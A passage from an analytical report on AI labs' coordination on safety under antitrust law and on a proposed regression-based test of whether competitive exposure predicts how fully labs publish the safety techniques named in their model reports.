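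Labs disagree about whether they need a waiver to coordinate on safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the government should issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need one to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. The three companies had already been talking for several weeks. Lehane compared this to safety cooperation between airlines.

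Outside experts mostly agree with OpenAI on the exemption, though not necessarily on the legal risk. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work under current law, which would suit the authority the three labs are planning. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

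A change in the law would help show how much antitrust matters. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, whom Senator Banks's office (2026) quoted in support of the bill, said that companies without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". If Congress passed the exemption and labs still shared little, there would have to be another reason for their silence.

The withdrawal of the guidelines in December 2024 is a weaker version of this test. Legal uncertainty increased, yet the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models both followed within nine months. Antitrust fears evidently did not prevent all cooperation, but labs might have cooperated more with the guidelines in place. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from legal uncertainty lies in collaborations that never happen,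 which nobody can count.

### A test that could settle more

Model reports offer a partial way around the problem of unpublished work, because they sometimes name a technique that the lab has never described. Researchers could use them as follows:

1. List every safety technique that the main labs name in their model reports over, say, three years. Fix the list before looking for papers about the techniques.
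2. Write a description of each technique in the same format and at the same length, without saying how much the lab disclosed.
3. Have three outsiders score each technique separately with the rubric, and take the median for each criterion. They should score every technique as if the lab were about to release the full recipe, and as of the date when the report first named it.
4. Have other people record how much the lab had disclosed a year later. They would use the five disclosure levels, plus a level 0 for techniques that the lab had only named.
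5. Estimate how the scores relate to the level of disclosure, while accounting for the rival causes.

The common date and level in step 3 prevent a circular result. Once a lab publishes a technique, rivals have it, so its score for rival uplift falls. Scorers who used today's situation would give published techniques low scores even if the scores had played no part in the decision to publish.

An ordered regression suits step 5 because the levels have an order but not equal distances between them. For each level k from 1 to 5, the model is

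log[P(Y ≥ k) ÷ P(Y < k)] = αₖ − βE − γP + rival causes + lab + year

Here Y is the disclosure level, E is the exposure score and P is the portability score, where a higher portability score means greater obstacles. The constant αₖ reflects how common each level is. The criteria predict that β is positive, meaning that greater exposure makes fuller disclosure less likely. They make no firm prediction about γ. Scorers would also rate each technique for danger of misuse, risk of embarrassment, the effort needed to write it up and its appeal to potential recruits. The lab term accounts for lasting differences in staff values. Measuring the effect of antitrust concerns would require a separate study of private exchanges, since those concerns should have little effect on publication.

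About 150 techniques would be a reasonable sample. This assumes that each extra point of exposure halves the odds of fuller disclosure, that exposure scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that 40% of techniques stay at level 0, 25% reach level 2 and the rest are spread over the other levels. Under those assumptions, a test would need about 53 techniques for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the rival causes account for half of the variation in exposure, the number doubles to 107. If 30% of the variation in scores is also noise, it rises to about 153. At 20 minutes a score, three people each scoring 150 techniques would need 150 hours in total.

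The criteria would fail as predictors if β were close to zero or negative. With 150 techniques, an estimate of exactly zero would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 for the odds ratio per point, which would rule out a halving of the odds but not a small effect. The criteria would also fail if the effect of exposure disappeared once the model included misuse or publicity. Either result would show that labs decide on other grounds, not that the criteria misjudge what a lab stands to lose.

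This rubric is new, and nobody has run the test with it. The four publication counts don't substitute for the test, because they sort papers by subject without scoring techniques or comparing what labs disclosed with what they withheld. The closest precedents are the studies of other industries that relate publication to knowledge spillovers and competing products.

Even a careful test would have some biases. Expert scorers would recognise famous techniques and know that the labs had published them. Researchers could ask the scorers to guess each technique's disclosure level, then repeat the analysis without the techniques whose levels they guessed confidently. Techniques at level 0 would also be harder to score, since scorers could learn little about what the lab does from a name such as "safety filtering". If they gave these techniques middling scores for lack of information, the test would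 understate the effect of exposure.

The most serious bias is that labs choose what to name. A lab may leave its most valuable technique out of the model report, and it rarely mentions methods it tried and abandoned. If labs leave out the most revealing techniques, the list will contain too few cases of high exposure and no disclosure, and the criteria will look less accurate than they are. A government institute with confidential access to several labs could estimate this gap by comparing the public list with the techniques the labs use.
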